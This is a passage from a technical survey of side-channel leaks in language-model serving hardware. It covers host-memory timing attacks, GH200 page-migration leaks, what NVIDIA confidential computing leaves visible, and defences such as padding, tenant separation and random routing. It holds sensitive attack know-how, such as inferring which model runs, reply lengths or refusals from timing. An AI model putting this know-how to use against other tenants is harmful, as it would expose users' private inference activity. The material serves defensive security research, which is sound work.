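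Song and colleagues tried hard to find a signal in a common production set-up, vLLM with LMCache, where LMCache moves the KV cache to host memory. The table shows how well the attacker could distinguish an active 7-billion-parameter model from an idle one on the rented server. An AUROC of 0.5 means the attacker did no better than chance.

| Serving conditions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Most requests reuse stored KV-cache data | 0.497 |
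| No request reuses stored data | 0.495 |
| 48 requests at once, with writes peaking at 8.47 GB/s | 0.495 |
| Small host buffer, with writes averaging 1.0 GB/s | 0.496 |

The attacker also could not tell whether a particular request had reused stored data (AUROC 0.522, where 0.5 is chance). Running up to four copies of the system, so that their transfers overlapped, made no difference.

The likely reason is that this software writes to host memory in bursts of about 16 milliseconds between computations, so most of the time it writes nothing. In a test with artificial traffic, a continuous stream of 50 GB per second gave an AUROC of 0.85, but short bursts at the same speed gave 0.54. The bursts also carried much less data, about 8 GB per second on average. Continuous traffic at that average rate gave an AUROC of 0.57, only slightly higher than the bursts. The low average rate may therefore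 explain the null result equally well.

In another experiment with artificial traffic, writes averaging less than about 2 GB per second caused no detectable delay. That is a high rate for offloaded inference. Qwen3-32B produces about 254 KB of KV-cache data per token, so storing it in host memory would reach 2 GB per second only at about 7,900 tokens per second. KTransformers, which runs DeepSeek-V3's experts on the CPU, would reach that rate at about 2,500 tokens per second.

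The threshold is rough because it comes from a single run with 15 or 16 comparisons per setting. It also depends on the machine, and on the workstation the attacker detected a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote less than 1 GB per second. Average write speed alone also does not determine whether detection works. A 7-billion-parameter model with a comparable average rate gave an AUROC of only 0.53. It took about 1.3 seconds per token, which spread its writes out over time, and its long replies gave the attacker's idle read time more chance to drift. On the workstation, that idle time could shift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, many times the size of the signal.

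Song and colleagues planned to tell hardware and cloud companies about the attack but had not reported doing so, and no vendor has published a reply. Their experiments suggest two defences: placing customers on separate memory controllers and keeping the footprint constant.

### Page migration on a shared Grace Hopper chip

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature is meant to let customers who do not trust each other share a GPU. It divides the GPU into partitions with their own hardware, such as separate slices of the cache. In *Behind Bars* (2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues found that some information still leaks across the cache partitions. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found another leak, one that does not involve the cache, in NVIDIA's GH200 Grace Hopper chip.

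The GH200's GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. To speed up repeated reads, the chip counts how often the GPU uses each region of CPU memory. When a region reaches 256 reads, the default threshold, the chip notifies the driver, which moves the 64 KB page the GPU read last into the GPU's own memory. The researchers found that the chip has 256 of these counters, each covering 2 MB, and that all partitions share them. Customers run in separate containers, but one driver moves the pages for all of them.

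A spy program can use the shared counters to detect a victim's memory accesses. It reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, waits, and then makes the last few reads. If the page moves, the counter was still tracking it; if not, the victim's accesses probably made the chip reassign the counter. This method identified, with about 94% accuracy, which of ten small GPU programs a victim was running, but only after the researchers modified the programs to use ordinary CPU memory.

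The driver leaks information even when the victim does not use those counters. The spy triggers a move and checks how many more reads it can make before the page arrives, normally 20 to 30. The number rises when the driver is busy with the victim's work, such as starting a program or reserving memory. The spy used these delays to identify which of 20 language models the victim was running, with up to 94% accuracy. A classifier trained on one cloud provider's machines and tested on another's was 72% accurate, compared with 5% for guessing. That test relied on the burst of activity while a model loads, which a spy who arrived later would miss.

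The researchers then estimated how many tokens a victim had processed. They ran Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, on 20 short prompts, one at a time. The spy detected the activity that marks the end of the victim's work and converted its time into a number of tokens. The estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average and explained 92% of the variation in the true totals.

This method mostly measures the length of the reply, although the paper describes it as estimating the prompt length. The time depends mainly on the number of reply tokens, which ranged from 9 to 128, while the prompts listed in the paper had 8 to 18 tokens. The test recordings also appear to come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings, so the error could be larger for new prompts.

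The victim also generated only about three tokens per second, so 4.6 tokens took about 1.5 seconds. At 100 tokens per second, the same difference would last only 46 milliseconds. The spy's end marker could also be absent in a real service, because it came from the victim shutting down its work on the GPU, and a server normally stays running between requests. With several requests in a batch, the spy would at best detect the end of the batch's work, not the end of one person's reply.

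NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it did not consider them a security issue. It said that the leaked information is coarse and that customers who do not trust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection, because the contention arises in the counters and the driver. They add that the driver could cause similar delays between customers on systems with several GH200 chips.

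The researchers are right about NVLink. Their experiments worked between MIG partitions of a single GPU, a kind of sharing that MIG is meant to make safe. But their reply does not answer the point about coarseness, and elsewhere they describe most of their attacks as coarse-grained. A customer may care if an attacker learns which model it runs, but none of the attacks recovered any words from a prompt.

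They do describe a possible finer attack. Each counter covers a 2 MB region but a page is only 64 KB, so a spy's page could share a counter with the victim's data. The spy could bring the counter close to its limit, let the victim run, and then count how many more reads it takes to move the page. They say this could reveal, to within 5%, how often the victim used the region. In an MoE model that kept its experts in CPU memory, such a count could show whether a particular expert had run. But the spy would need a page in the same region as the expert, which would be difficult if the model filled whole regions, and the researchers did not try the attack on a language model.

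### Length and content

These attacks reveal when a model is running and for how long, which is far less information than the text it wrote. The totals in the Gemma experiment ranged from roughly 20 to 150 tokens. With a typical error of 4.6 tokens in either direction, the spy could distinguish about 14 lengths, or just under 4 bits of information. Identifying a single token in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary takes 17.6 bits. Learning whether the model refused gives the spy at most 1 bit.

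A few bits can still matter if the observer already knows the possible replies. If a clinic's software sends a short standard letter for a normal result and a long one for an abnormal result, the length alone could reveal the result. Activity over a day could also show when someone works. The attacks on encrypted chatbot traffic learned more because they recorded a series of message sizes and times for each reply, whereas the host-memory attack uses only one duration per reply.

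To recover the words of a text from offloading traffic, an attacker would need a signal that changes with the words, such as which experts the GPU fetches, and would have to follow it for each token and layer. The attack by Song and colleagues barely detects transfers from host memory to the GPU, which carry the experts, and it took only about 340 to 800 measurements per second. DeepSeek-V2-Lite took about 90 milliseconds per token in tests by Ding and colleagues, so an attacker measuring at that rate would get one to three measurements per layer. On the workstation, Song and colleagues needed half a second of measurements even to detect that a model was active.

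The older method in *LockedDown* may be better suited to expert offloading, because it times transfers from host memory to the GPU. Copying one of the 17.3 MB experts from the earlier example takes about 0.7 milliseconds, while copying a 32 KB block takes about 1.3 microseconds plus the time to start the copy. A spy program could therefore make dozens of measurements during each fetch and perhaps count the experts missing from the cache. The spy would have to run on the same GPU as the victim, as a malicious program on a personal computer might.

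Even then, the spy would learn only the number of fetches. It would also need to separate one layer from the next, which *Invisible Probe* could not do with the models it observed.

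## What encrypting the links hides and what it leaves visible

Encrypting a link hides the content of a message but does not by itself hide its size, its timing, or which devices sent and received it. *Hermes Attack* showed that a customer could copy a neural network because it crossed the PCIe link unencrypted, and encryption would have stopped that theft. Encryption would do much less against the host-memory attack by Song and colleagues, which never reads the victim's data and depends only on when the victim's transfers happen and how many pages they touch.

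### Content and pattern

Let P(x) be the traffic pattern that a system produces when it processes the text x, meaning the sender, receiver, size and time of every message. Sound encryption ensures that someone watching the links cannot tell two texts x and x′ apart if

P(x) = P(x′).

Encrypting the links does not guarantee that an observer can't tell two texts apart if they produce different traffic patterns. To hide the pattern, a system has to make P(x), the traffic pattern for a text x, the same for every text it might process, which would make its traffic oblivious.

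In the earlier example with four GPUs, GPU 1 sent two copies of token A's vector to GPU 2 if the router picked experts 3 and 4, and one copy each to GPUs 2 and 4 if it picked experts 3 and 8. With DeepSeek-V3's vector size, GPU 1 would send 14,336 bytes to one GPU or 7,168 bytes to each of two. Encryption would add a few bytes to each message, but an observer who could see sizes and destinations could still tell the two cases apart.

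NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt data with AES-GCM, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). This cipher's output is as long as its input, plus a short tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. It also uses a number that changes with every message, so the same data encrypts differently each time. If a GPU fetched the same expert twice, an observer could not recognise the expert by its encrypted bytes, but would still see two transfers of the same size.

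### The protected path from prompt to reply

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. The GPU works with a confidential VM on the CPU. Before the VM uses the GPU, the two agree on secret keys, and the VM can check a signed report that the GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware.

The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory directly. To send a prompt, software in the VM encrypts the tokens and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that the operator can read. The GPU copies the encrypted data over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the data into a protected region of its own memory, which a firewall stops the host from reading. The GPU runs the model on unencrypted data there, and the reply's tokens return by the same route. The VM also encrypts most of the commands that tell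 the GPU what to compute.

The two generations differ most in how they treat traffic between GPUs. Hopper has a mode called Protected PCIe, which can assign eight GPUs to one confidential VM and encrypts the PCIe links but not NVLink. An attacker who tapped NVLink could read the vectors in an expert-parallel dispatch, and Luo and colleagues showed that such vectors can reveal most of a text. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decision to leave NVLink unencrypted to performance, citing an NVIDIA presentation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) adds that the H100 does not encrypt its memory, although reading that memory would take a sophisticated physical attack on the chip.

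NVIDIA's first description of the H100, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), suggested that NVLink traffic was encrypted. It named both PCIe and NVLink as connections an attacker might tap, and said that the GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it. The 2025 version mentions only PCIe in the same passage and states elsewhere that Hopper's NVLink traffic stays unencrypted.

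Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs in one VM, including the dispatches and combines of expert parallelism. Software support came later. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed confidential computing for single Blackwell GPUs only, and listed eight-GPU use only for Hopper. By 2026, researchers were running language models on eight Blackwell B200s with encrypted NVLink. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the protection is now also available on the newer Rubin GPUs, in NVLink-connected racks of 72.

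### The price of encryption on Blackwell

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of the same work on one server with confidential computing on and off. It does not test whether the protection holds. The table gives its results for single operations.

| Operation | Encryption off | Encryption on |
|---|---|---|
| Launch one piece of work on a GPU | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
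| Small write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs |
| All-to-all among four GPUs | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s |
| All-reduce among four GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s |
| Copy from host memory to a GPU | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |

In an all-reduce, GPUs exchange and add up partial results, as in tensor parallelism. The paper reports a 10% loss for both collective exchanges, but the speeds it reports imply 13% for the all-to-all and 16% for the all-reduce. A separate test of host-to-GPU copies reached about 10 GB/s with encryption on. More CPU threads did not increase the speed, because only about one CPU core encrypts data for each GPU at a time.

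These slowdowns mostly disappear in a well-configured service. MiniMax-M2.7, an MoE model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3% of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 2,048. With replies of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14%, because the prompt's large exchanges then made up more of the work. With unmodified serving software, a single GPU lost 34% to 39% of its throughput, mainly because it had to wait while the server copied each step's new tokens back. A software change reduced that loss to under 1%. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4% to 8% on a single H100.

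The way of splitting a model that loses the least performance to encryption may also reveal the most through its traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured the performance loss from encryption in two MoE models as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the first, pairs of GPUs split the attention computation by tensor parallelism, and the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5%. In the second, the GPUs split only the experts, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. They therefore recommend expert parallelism over tensor parallelism, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs. But only expert-parallel messages vary in size with the router's choices, so an operator who follows this advice reduces the performance loss but makes the traffic pattern depend more on the text.

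By contrast, encryption slows offloading so much that Asad and Grunseid advise against it. Encryption also makes cache misses easier to time. Copying one of the 17.3 MB experts from the earlier example would take about 0.3 milliseconds at 51.6 GB/s without encryption and 1.7 milliseconds at 10 GB/s with it. The copying time for a token that finds 60% of its 156 experts in the cache and one that finds 40% would differ by about 10 milliseconds without encryption and 54 milliseconds with it. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they show that encryption can hide the content of a transfer while making its timing clearer.

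Encryption currently makes it hard to spread a model over several servers. Turning on confidential computing blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data must pass through both servers' CPUs and their encrypted bounce buffers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s for confidential H100 instances and 40 GB/s for ordinary ones. If each of a server's eight GPUs reached 3 GB/s, the total would be about a third of the 74 GB/s of dispatch traffic calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V3. A newer standard, TDISP, lets a GPU or network card exchange encrypted data with a confidential VM directly, without a bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid expect it to make RDMA possible again, but their server did not yet support TDISP.

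### What each observer still sees

Most of the information that remains after encryption follows from how the hardware works, and researchers have measured only part of it.

| Observer | Still visible after encryption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | Slowdown of its own transfers | Inferred from attacks on unencrypted systems |
| Another user of the service | Timing of its own replies | Inferred from measured slowdowns |
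| Operator | Some command details in plaintext | Measured on one H100 |
| Operator | Size and time of copies between CPU and GPU | Partly measured on one H100, otherwise inferred |
| Intruder on the network | Packet sizes, times and destinations | Inferred for GPU traffic, measured for chatbot replies |

Confidential computing protects against a **co-tenant** partly by keeping it off the victim's GPU. NVIDIA gives each confidential VM whole GPUs, which rules out attacks such as the one in *LockedDown*, where the spy ran on the same GPU as the victim. In full confidential mode, NVIDIA also disables the GPU's performance counters, because they could help an attacker infer what the GPU is doing. The operator can set this mode separately for each GPU, so a co-tenant's own GPU might run in ordinary mode with its counters on. There appear to be no published tests of whether those counters would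 include a confidential neighbour's NVLink traffic.

Encryption doesn't stop a co-tenant from timing shared host memory, because the attacker times its own reads. It could strengthen the signal, because the CPU has to write encrypted data into the bounce buffer before the GPU copies it, which adds traffic to the memory controller. But it could weaken the signal if the driver keeps reusing a few small buffers. Asad and Grunseid found that the data moved in pieces of about 517 KB, matching the size of the bounce buffers. Reusing a few of these would keep the footprint far below the 24 MiB at which the effect found by Song and colleagues levelled off. Song and colleagues did not test a confidential VM, so nobody knows whether encryption strengthens or weakens the signal overall.

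NVIDIA also restricts some of the GPU's timing functions in confidential mode to prevent timing side channels, but this doesn't remove every clock. Asad and Grunseid took their own measurements with a timer register on the GPU. The restriction also applies only to programs in the protected VM, and a co-tenant's program runs outside it.

**Another user of the same service** sees only the timing of their own replies. With encryption, their wait T(X) = α + Xδ still grows with the number of active requests X, because the extra time to launch work on the GPU mainly raises the fixed part α. At a batch size of eight, one step of a model with nine billion parameters took 6.79 milliseconds with encryption and 4.51 without.

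The operator can see the most. Gu and colleagues examined part of what is visible to it, using a confidential VM with one H100. The driver exchanges commands with a control processor on the GPU through shared host memory. The researchers read that memory from outside the VM and found that the commands were encrypted but their headers were in plaintext. The headers contain sequence numbers, the number of pieces in each message and pointers to the next message. If a message has more than one piece, an observer can often tell which type of command it carries. An operator could also compromise integrity by changing the pointers to repeat, reorder or skip commands.

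The same study timed 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the control processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than transfers of 8 to 256 bytes, but the smaller sizes were hard to tell apart. The researchers took these timings inside the VM and infer that an operator who watches the command channel could see the same difference. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and either making such operations take constant time or adding random delays. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

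These results are weak evidence about whether a user's text is exposed. They concern the driver's own messages, while prompts, replies and model weights mostly travel through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software. The researchers could not inspect that software and marked the security of its data path as unknown. They did not try to infer anything about a prompt in their tests.

The bounce buffer's design suggests that an operator could also learn about a request by counting the copies that pass through it. If a model fits on its GPUs, little data crosses PCIe during decode apart from each step's new tokens, so the operator could learn the length of a reply from the number of copies when the server handles one request at a time. If the model fetches experts from host memory, each 17.3 MB expert would pass through the buffer in about 34 pieces. The operator could count the fetches, but the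 pieces would not show which expert they belong to. To identify the expert, the operator could watch which memory pages the VM reads, as Jo and colleagues did when they recovered text from a confidential VM.

NVLink traffic inside a Blackwell server is harder for the operator to observe because it never enters host memory. The NVLink switches still need each message's destination to deliver it, so whoever controls the switches could presumably see the destination and the message's size. Encryption also doesn't remove the delay caused by an uneven load. At the all-to-all speeds in the table, one extra vector of 7,168 bytes for the busiest GPU would add about 48 nanoseconds without encryption and 55 with it.

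**An intruder on the network** between servers can still see packet sizes, times and destinations. Classifiers have recognised the topic of a chatbot's reply from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, but no published study has tried this on encrypted traffic between the servers of an expert-parallel model. If one encrypted tunnel carries all the traffic between two servers, the intruder sees the total but not which GPUs exchanged it. In DeepSeek's decode layout, this would hide which of the eight experts on a server received a vector, but not which server received it.

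### Whether side channels belong in the threat model

A threat model lists the attacks that a protection is meant to stop. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software attacks, basic physical attacks, cryptographic attacks and attempts to replay old data or restore old software. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, in which an attacker stops the system from working. Side channels are on neither list, in this version or the 2023 one.

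Both versions have a section on side-channel attacks, but it covers remote-management access and debugging ports, which could give an attacker direct access to a machine. A separate passage explains why NVIDIA turns off the performance counters. Neither version discusses the size or timing of encrypted transfers. NVIDIA therefore takes responsibility for some side channels without stating whether the others count as failures of the protection. In its reply to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, it described the leaks they found as coarse and not a security issue, which suggests that it would not count coarse side channels as failures.

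There are reasons to leave traffic patterns out of a security promise. The pattern depends largely on the serving software, which the customer chooses, and NVIDIA cannot make every program's traffic pattern independent of the data being processed. Padding every message to its largest possible size could increase traffic many times over. A promise limited to content is also easier to check, because a tester can try to decrypt the data but cannot rule out every possible inference from its timing.

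Confidential computing should arguably cover side channels, because it exists to protect data from the operator, who is best placed to exploit them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists resistance to side channels, including timing, caches, buses and page faults, as one of nine security goals. It also lists leakage from models that write one token at a time as an open problem. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) identifies shared connections between CPUs and GPUs as another source of leaks and describes the risks of extending CPU protections to GPUs as still uncertain.

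Much of the disagreement is about who can fix a leak. Only NVIDIA can encrypt the plaintext headers that Gu and colleagues found or change how its driver handles small transfers, so it is hard to justify leaving those leaks to the customer. The uneven sizes of expert-parallel messages come from the model and the serving software, so the customer or the company that runs the model can change them without NVIDIA's help. But the customer would first have to know that the encryption does not hide these sizes, and NVIDIA does not include them in its lists of threats.

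## Padding, placement and random routing as defences

Encryption leaves the sizes, times and destinations of messages visible. To hide these, an operator has to change the traffic or keep the observer away from it. Researchers have tested padding, which adds dummy data to even out the messages, and placing customers on separate parts of a server. They have proposed other defences, such as random routing, without measuring how much text these would protect.

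### What oblivious traffic costs

Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026), in *TENNOR*, call a computation oblivious if any two inputs of the same length produce memory access patterns that an observer with realistic computing power cannot tell apart. Applied to traffic between devices, the definition requires that any two texts of the same length produce traffic patterns that such an observer cannot tell apart, so the sizes, destinations and sending times of the messages cannot depend on the words.

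This definition treats length as public, so oblivious traffic could still reveal how long a reply is, as Song and colleagues inferred from host memory. Padding every text to the next power of two in length would hide most of this information, but it could nearly double the number of tokens.

Suppose each of the four GPUs from the earlier example holds 100 tokens, and the router again picks two of eight experts for each token. Each GPU must deliver 200 vector copies. If the choices are spread evenly, 50 copies stay on the GPU and 50 go to each of the other three. In the most uneven case, all 100 of GPU 1's tokens need both experts on GPU 2, so GPU 1 sends it 200 copies. For the traffic to be oblivious, every GPU must always send 200 vectors to every other GPU, most of them dummies.

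| What each GPU sends | Copies sent to the other three GPUs | What the sizes reveal besides length |
|---|---|---|
| One copy per chosen expert, unpadded | 150 on average | The traffic matrix |
| One copy per chosen expert, padded to the largest message (say 80) | 240 | The size of the largest message |
| One copy per chosen expert, padded to the maximum | 600 | Nothing |
| One copy per destination GPU, unpadded | 139 on average | How many tokens need each GPU |
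| One copy per destination GPU, padded to the maximum | 300 | Nothing |

In the last row, every GPU sends every token to every other GPU. One AWS Neuron configuration already uses this pattern, called an all-gather, so at least one serving system has oblivious message sizes, though not as a defence.

With P GPUs, E experts and k experts chosen per token, if a token is sent once for each chosen expert, padding to the maximum multiplies the traffic by the smaller of P and E/k. In the example both are 4. For DeepSeek-V3, which picks 8 of 256 experts, the factor is 32 on 32 or more GPUs. For Kimi K3, which picks 16 of 896, it would be up to 56 if an operator ran it with expert parallelism. Padding adds proportionally the most traffic in the sparsest models, which gain the most from running only a few experts.

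The dummies also have to take as long to process as real vectors. If a GPU discarded them on arrival, it would finish sooner when it had few real vectors, and its timing would reveal the load. Running the experts on the dummies removes this difference but increases computation by the same factor as the traffic.

An offloading system could make its PCIe traffic oblivious by fetching every chosen expert for every token, even those already in the GPU's cache. The cache would then save no time. In the earlier example based on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fetching would take about 108 ms per token, instead of 54 ms with a cache that holds half the needed experts.

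Constant traffic on the link would not hide which expert's memory the CPU reads. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides this by making extra reads and writes and periodically shuffling the data, so that an observer learns only the number of operations, but it is slow. Qu and colleagues designed a method for one task, hiding which neurons a network activates during training, that ran 13 to 470 times faster per batch than an ORAM version. They tested it on classifiers with very wide output layers, not on language models, and did not try to prevent timing attacks.

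### Padding in an encrypted genome model

*CipherGenome* reports the only measurements of padding for an MoE model among the defences discussed here. Yang and Liu designed the system for a laboratory that wants to analyse private DNA on rented GPUs. The laboratory's own computer runs the router and everything else outside the experts. It encrypts the experts' inputs so that the rented servers can compute on them without decrypting them. The program that forwards these inputs has no access to the DNA, but it needs the number of tokens each expert receives.

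Yang and Liu used the DNA model described earlier, whose router picks two of eight experts in each of 24 layers. For each padding scheme, they repeated their test of identifying one of 16 genomes, using only the token counts visible under that scheme. Even the baseline pads each expert's count up to a multiple of 256.

| Tokens | Padding | Accuracy (chance is 6.25%) | Data sent, relative to the baseline |
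|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Baseline | 54.9% | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | To the layer's busiest expert, in steps of 256 | 8.9% | 1.38 |
| 1,024 | To the layer's busiest expert, in steps of 16 | 25.0% | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | Full | 6.25% | 2.71 |
| 4,096 | Baseline | 78.8% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | To the layer's busiest expert, in steps of 256 | 23.3% | 1.22 |
| 4,096 | To the layer's busiest expert, in steps of 16 | 43.8% | 1.12 |

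The data column counts token slots, including those filled by dummies. Full padding presumably gives each expert room for all 1,024 tokens, or 8,192 slots per layer. That is four times the 2,048 slots the real tokens need, as in the example with four GPUs. The reported factor is only 2.71 because the baseline's rounding already adds about 48%, which also explains how padding in steps of 16 can send less data than the baseline and reveal less.

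Padding to the busiest expert still reveals that expert's token count in each layer, rounded up to the padding step. With 1,024 tokens, this number lies between 256 and 1,024. Steps of 256 allow four values, which reveal at most 2 bits per layer, while steps of 16 allow 49 values, or at most 5.6 bits. Over 24 layers, the limits are 48 and 135 bits, which fits the difference in accuracy.

The 8.9% could be a chance result, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6% to 15.2%. But the classifier was given only one 1,024-token window at a time. A bacterial genome, with millions of DNA letters, would fill hundreds of such windows, so an observer could combine even a weak signal from each. The results for 4,096 tokens support this, because traffic with the same padding revealed more about a longer sequence.

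Padding to the busiest expert in steps of 256 raised the time per window from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds. Expert parallelism without encryption or padding took 1.33 seconds. Yang and Liu did not report a time for full padding or measure how any of these schemes would affect a language model serving many users.

### Sending data to random places

Padding costs much less if the destinations are random. *Jodes* (2025) describes a method for combining database tables spread over several servers. If a server sends n records to p servers chosen at random, each message needs room for only slightly more than n/p records. For records with distinct keys, which a random function assigns to servers, the paper proves that

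U = (1 + c) n/p, with c = √(2.08 p (σ + 2 log p)/n),

is enough room except with probability 2^−σ. With four servers, 10,000 records and σ = 40, c is about 0.19, so the padding adds 19% to the traffic instead of the 300% that full padding would add.

Expert traffic does not meet the distinct-keys condition, because many tokens need the same expert. If half the tokens need one expert, assigning experts to GPUs at random still sends all of those tokens to one GPU. Sending each vector through a random GPU first would hide which GPU it started from, but the GPU that holds the popular expert would still receive more than the others.

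### Does an efficient system have to leak?

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, argue that a system that puts efficiency first cannot have zero leakage. They wrote about internet traffic, such as encrypted web browsing, but their theorem is general enough to apply to a GPU cluster. It has five premises:

1. Encryption, padding and the network change the original sequence of messages by at most C on average, according to some measure of distance.
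2. Two possible secrets, such as two texts, produce messages that differ on average by at least Δ in some statistic, for example the number of bytes sent.
3. A small change in the messages causes only a small change in the statistic, at most L times the distance.
4. The observer can still measure at least a fraction ρ of any difference that reaches the network, with ρ above zero.
5. The distortion is small enough that C < Δ/(2L).

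The proof follows the difference from the original messages to the observer. Padding can shift the average statistic for each text by at most LC, so it can close the gap between two texts by at most 2LC. A gap of at least Δ − 2LC remains, and the observer sees a fraction ρ of it. For two equally likely texts, the traffic then reveals at least

(1/(2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC)/2)²

bits about which text it was. In an example by Liu and colleagues, ρ is 0.8, Δ is 1 and LC is 0.2. An ideal observer could then guess the right text at least 62% of the time, and the formula gives about 0.04 bits.

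The theorem depends mainly on its fifth premise, which excludes padding strong enough to close the gap. It therefore cannot show that such padding is impossible. It does imply that a system with zero leakage must distort the traffic by at least Δ/(2L) for one of the two texts. Liu and colleagues accept that full padding would work, but consider its overhead too high in practice. They cite defences for web browsing that more than double the bandwidth.

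Ordinary expert-parallel traffic fits the premises well if the observer can count bytes. Encryption adds only a few bytes to each message, so C is small, and expert loads differ clearly between kinds of text. To make the two expert choices for token A in the earlier example look the same, GPU 1 would always have to send two copies to GPU 2 and one to GPU 4, for a total of three copies instead of two.

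The theorem fits other ways of serving a model less well. With tensor parallelism or an all-gather, Δ is zero for texts of the same length, because the message sizes never depend on the words. The second premise therefore fails, and someone who sees only message sizes cannot learn the words, even without extra padding. The fourth premise can fail too. Liu and colleagues treat ρ as a property of the observer that a system's designer cannot control, which is reasonable when the observer is recording packets on the internet. In a data centre, however, the operator decides which hardware a co-tenant shares and can sometimes bring ρ close to zero.

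### Two tested defences for shared host memory

Song and colleagues tested two defences against their own host-memory attack. The first, footprint flattening, makes every transfer touch about the same number of memory pages. Without it, the attacker could tell small-footprint transfers from large ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.96. Even when the attacker retrained its classifier on the defended traffic, its accuracy fell to 0.70 with the footprint padded to 64 MiB and to 0.47 with padding to 256 MiB. An attacker trying to separate two identical transfers scored 0.49, so the larger padding left nothing that this attacker could use. The test had only about 33 trials per condition, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.47 ran from 0.35 to 0.56.

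Song and colleagues tested this defence on artificial transfers, not a language model, and did not repeat the attacks on reply lengths and refusals with it switched on. Those attacks measure how long the model stays active, which a constant footprint does not hide if the transfers still stop when the reply ends. Transfer speed also still affects the attacker's reads once the footprint is large. To hide reply lengths, the server would have to keep writing at the same speed when no one is using the model. At 4 GB per second, the speed at which Song and colleagues measured the footprint's effect, this would come to about 350 TB a day.

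Song and colleagues did not measure the effect on throughput, delay or energy use, and they do not claim that it is small. They also suggest using larger memory pages, so that the same data needs fewer address translations, but have not tested this as a defence. In an earlier comparison, the signal was the same with 4 KiB and 2 MiB pages, though they could not confirm that the IOMMU had used the larger pages.

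The second defence puts customers who do not trust each other on separate memory controllers. This removed nearly all of the delay in the tests on the two-processor server described earlier. Separation does not depend on the victim's behaviour, so it should also stop the attacks on reply lengths and refusals, but Song and colleagues tested it only with artificial transfers.

The drawbacks of separation are also unmeasured. On a server with two controllers, it allows only two customers who do not trust each other, however many GPUs the server has. It would not work on the workstation, where both GPUs share one controller. An operator would also have to keep each customer's buffers in the right part of memory, and any GPU that had to access the other processor's memory would be slower.

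### Random routing

If a router picked experts uniformly at random, its choices would reveal nothing about the text, and no padding would be necessary. *UniPool* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how random routing affects accuracy in three open MoE models, though for a different purpose. It replaced the router with random choices in one layer at a time, for each layer in the model's deeper half, and measured accuracy on five tasks. On average, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-30B, for example, it fell from 73.0% to 72.1%.

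One random layer would protect very little, because the observer could still use all the others. Huang and colleagues did not randomise several layers at once, and they did not test the early layers. If the losses added up, the loss from 12 random layers would be 12 to 19 points, but the real loss could be larger or smaller.

Nuriyev and Kulp suggest adding noise to the router's scores instead, which would change only some of its choices. When they replaced a random share of the recorded choices, their decoder became less accurate but still worked, which gives some idea of how well the defence might work. They changed only the record, so the test did not show how much noise in the router would harm the model's replies.

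A milder option is to choose at random between experts that do similar work. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which sending tokens to the most similar expert in the same layer preserved accuracy. If the 32 experts in each layer of gpt-oss-20b formed 16 interchangeable pairs and the software picked one member of a pair at random, this would hide about one bit per choice, or 96 bits per token. The upper bound on the information in a trace would fall from 363 bits to about 267, still far more than the 17.6 needed to identify a token.

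### Reshuffling the experts

An observer who knows that GPU 5 received a vector learns which expert processed it only if they know which experts GPU 5 holds. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest renumbering the experts from time to time so that this knowledge goes out of date. Renumbering does not affect the model's replies. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper about hiding malware in the order of a model's weights, proves that a layer's output stays the same if the experts and the router's scores are reordered together.

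If the experts also move to different GPUs, the operator has to copy their weights. In DeepSeek's decode layout, a GPU holds one expert for each of 58 layers, or about 5.1 GB in total at 16 bits per weight. Copying these weights would take about 50 milliseconds at the full speed of an 800-gigabit-per-second network port. An operator could probably do this every few minutes with acceptable overhead.

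This defence is vulnerable to frequency analysis. When each letter of a message has been swapped for another, codebreakers match the most common symbol to the most common letter. An observer could likewise match the busiest GPU to the most popular expert, using popularity figures from their own copy of the model. Nuriyev and Kulp mention that an attacker could use frequency analysis to work out which GPU holds which experts, but they did not test this or measure how well their decoder works when the experts are renumbered.

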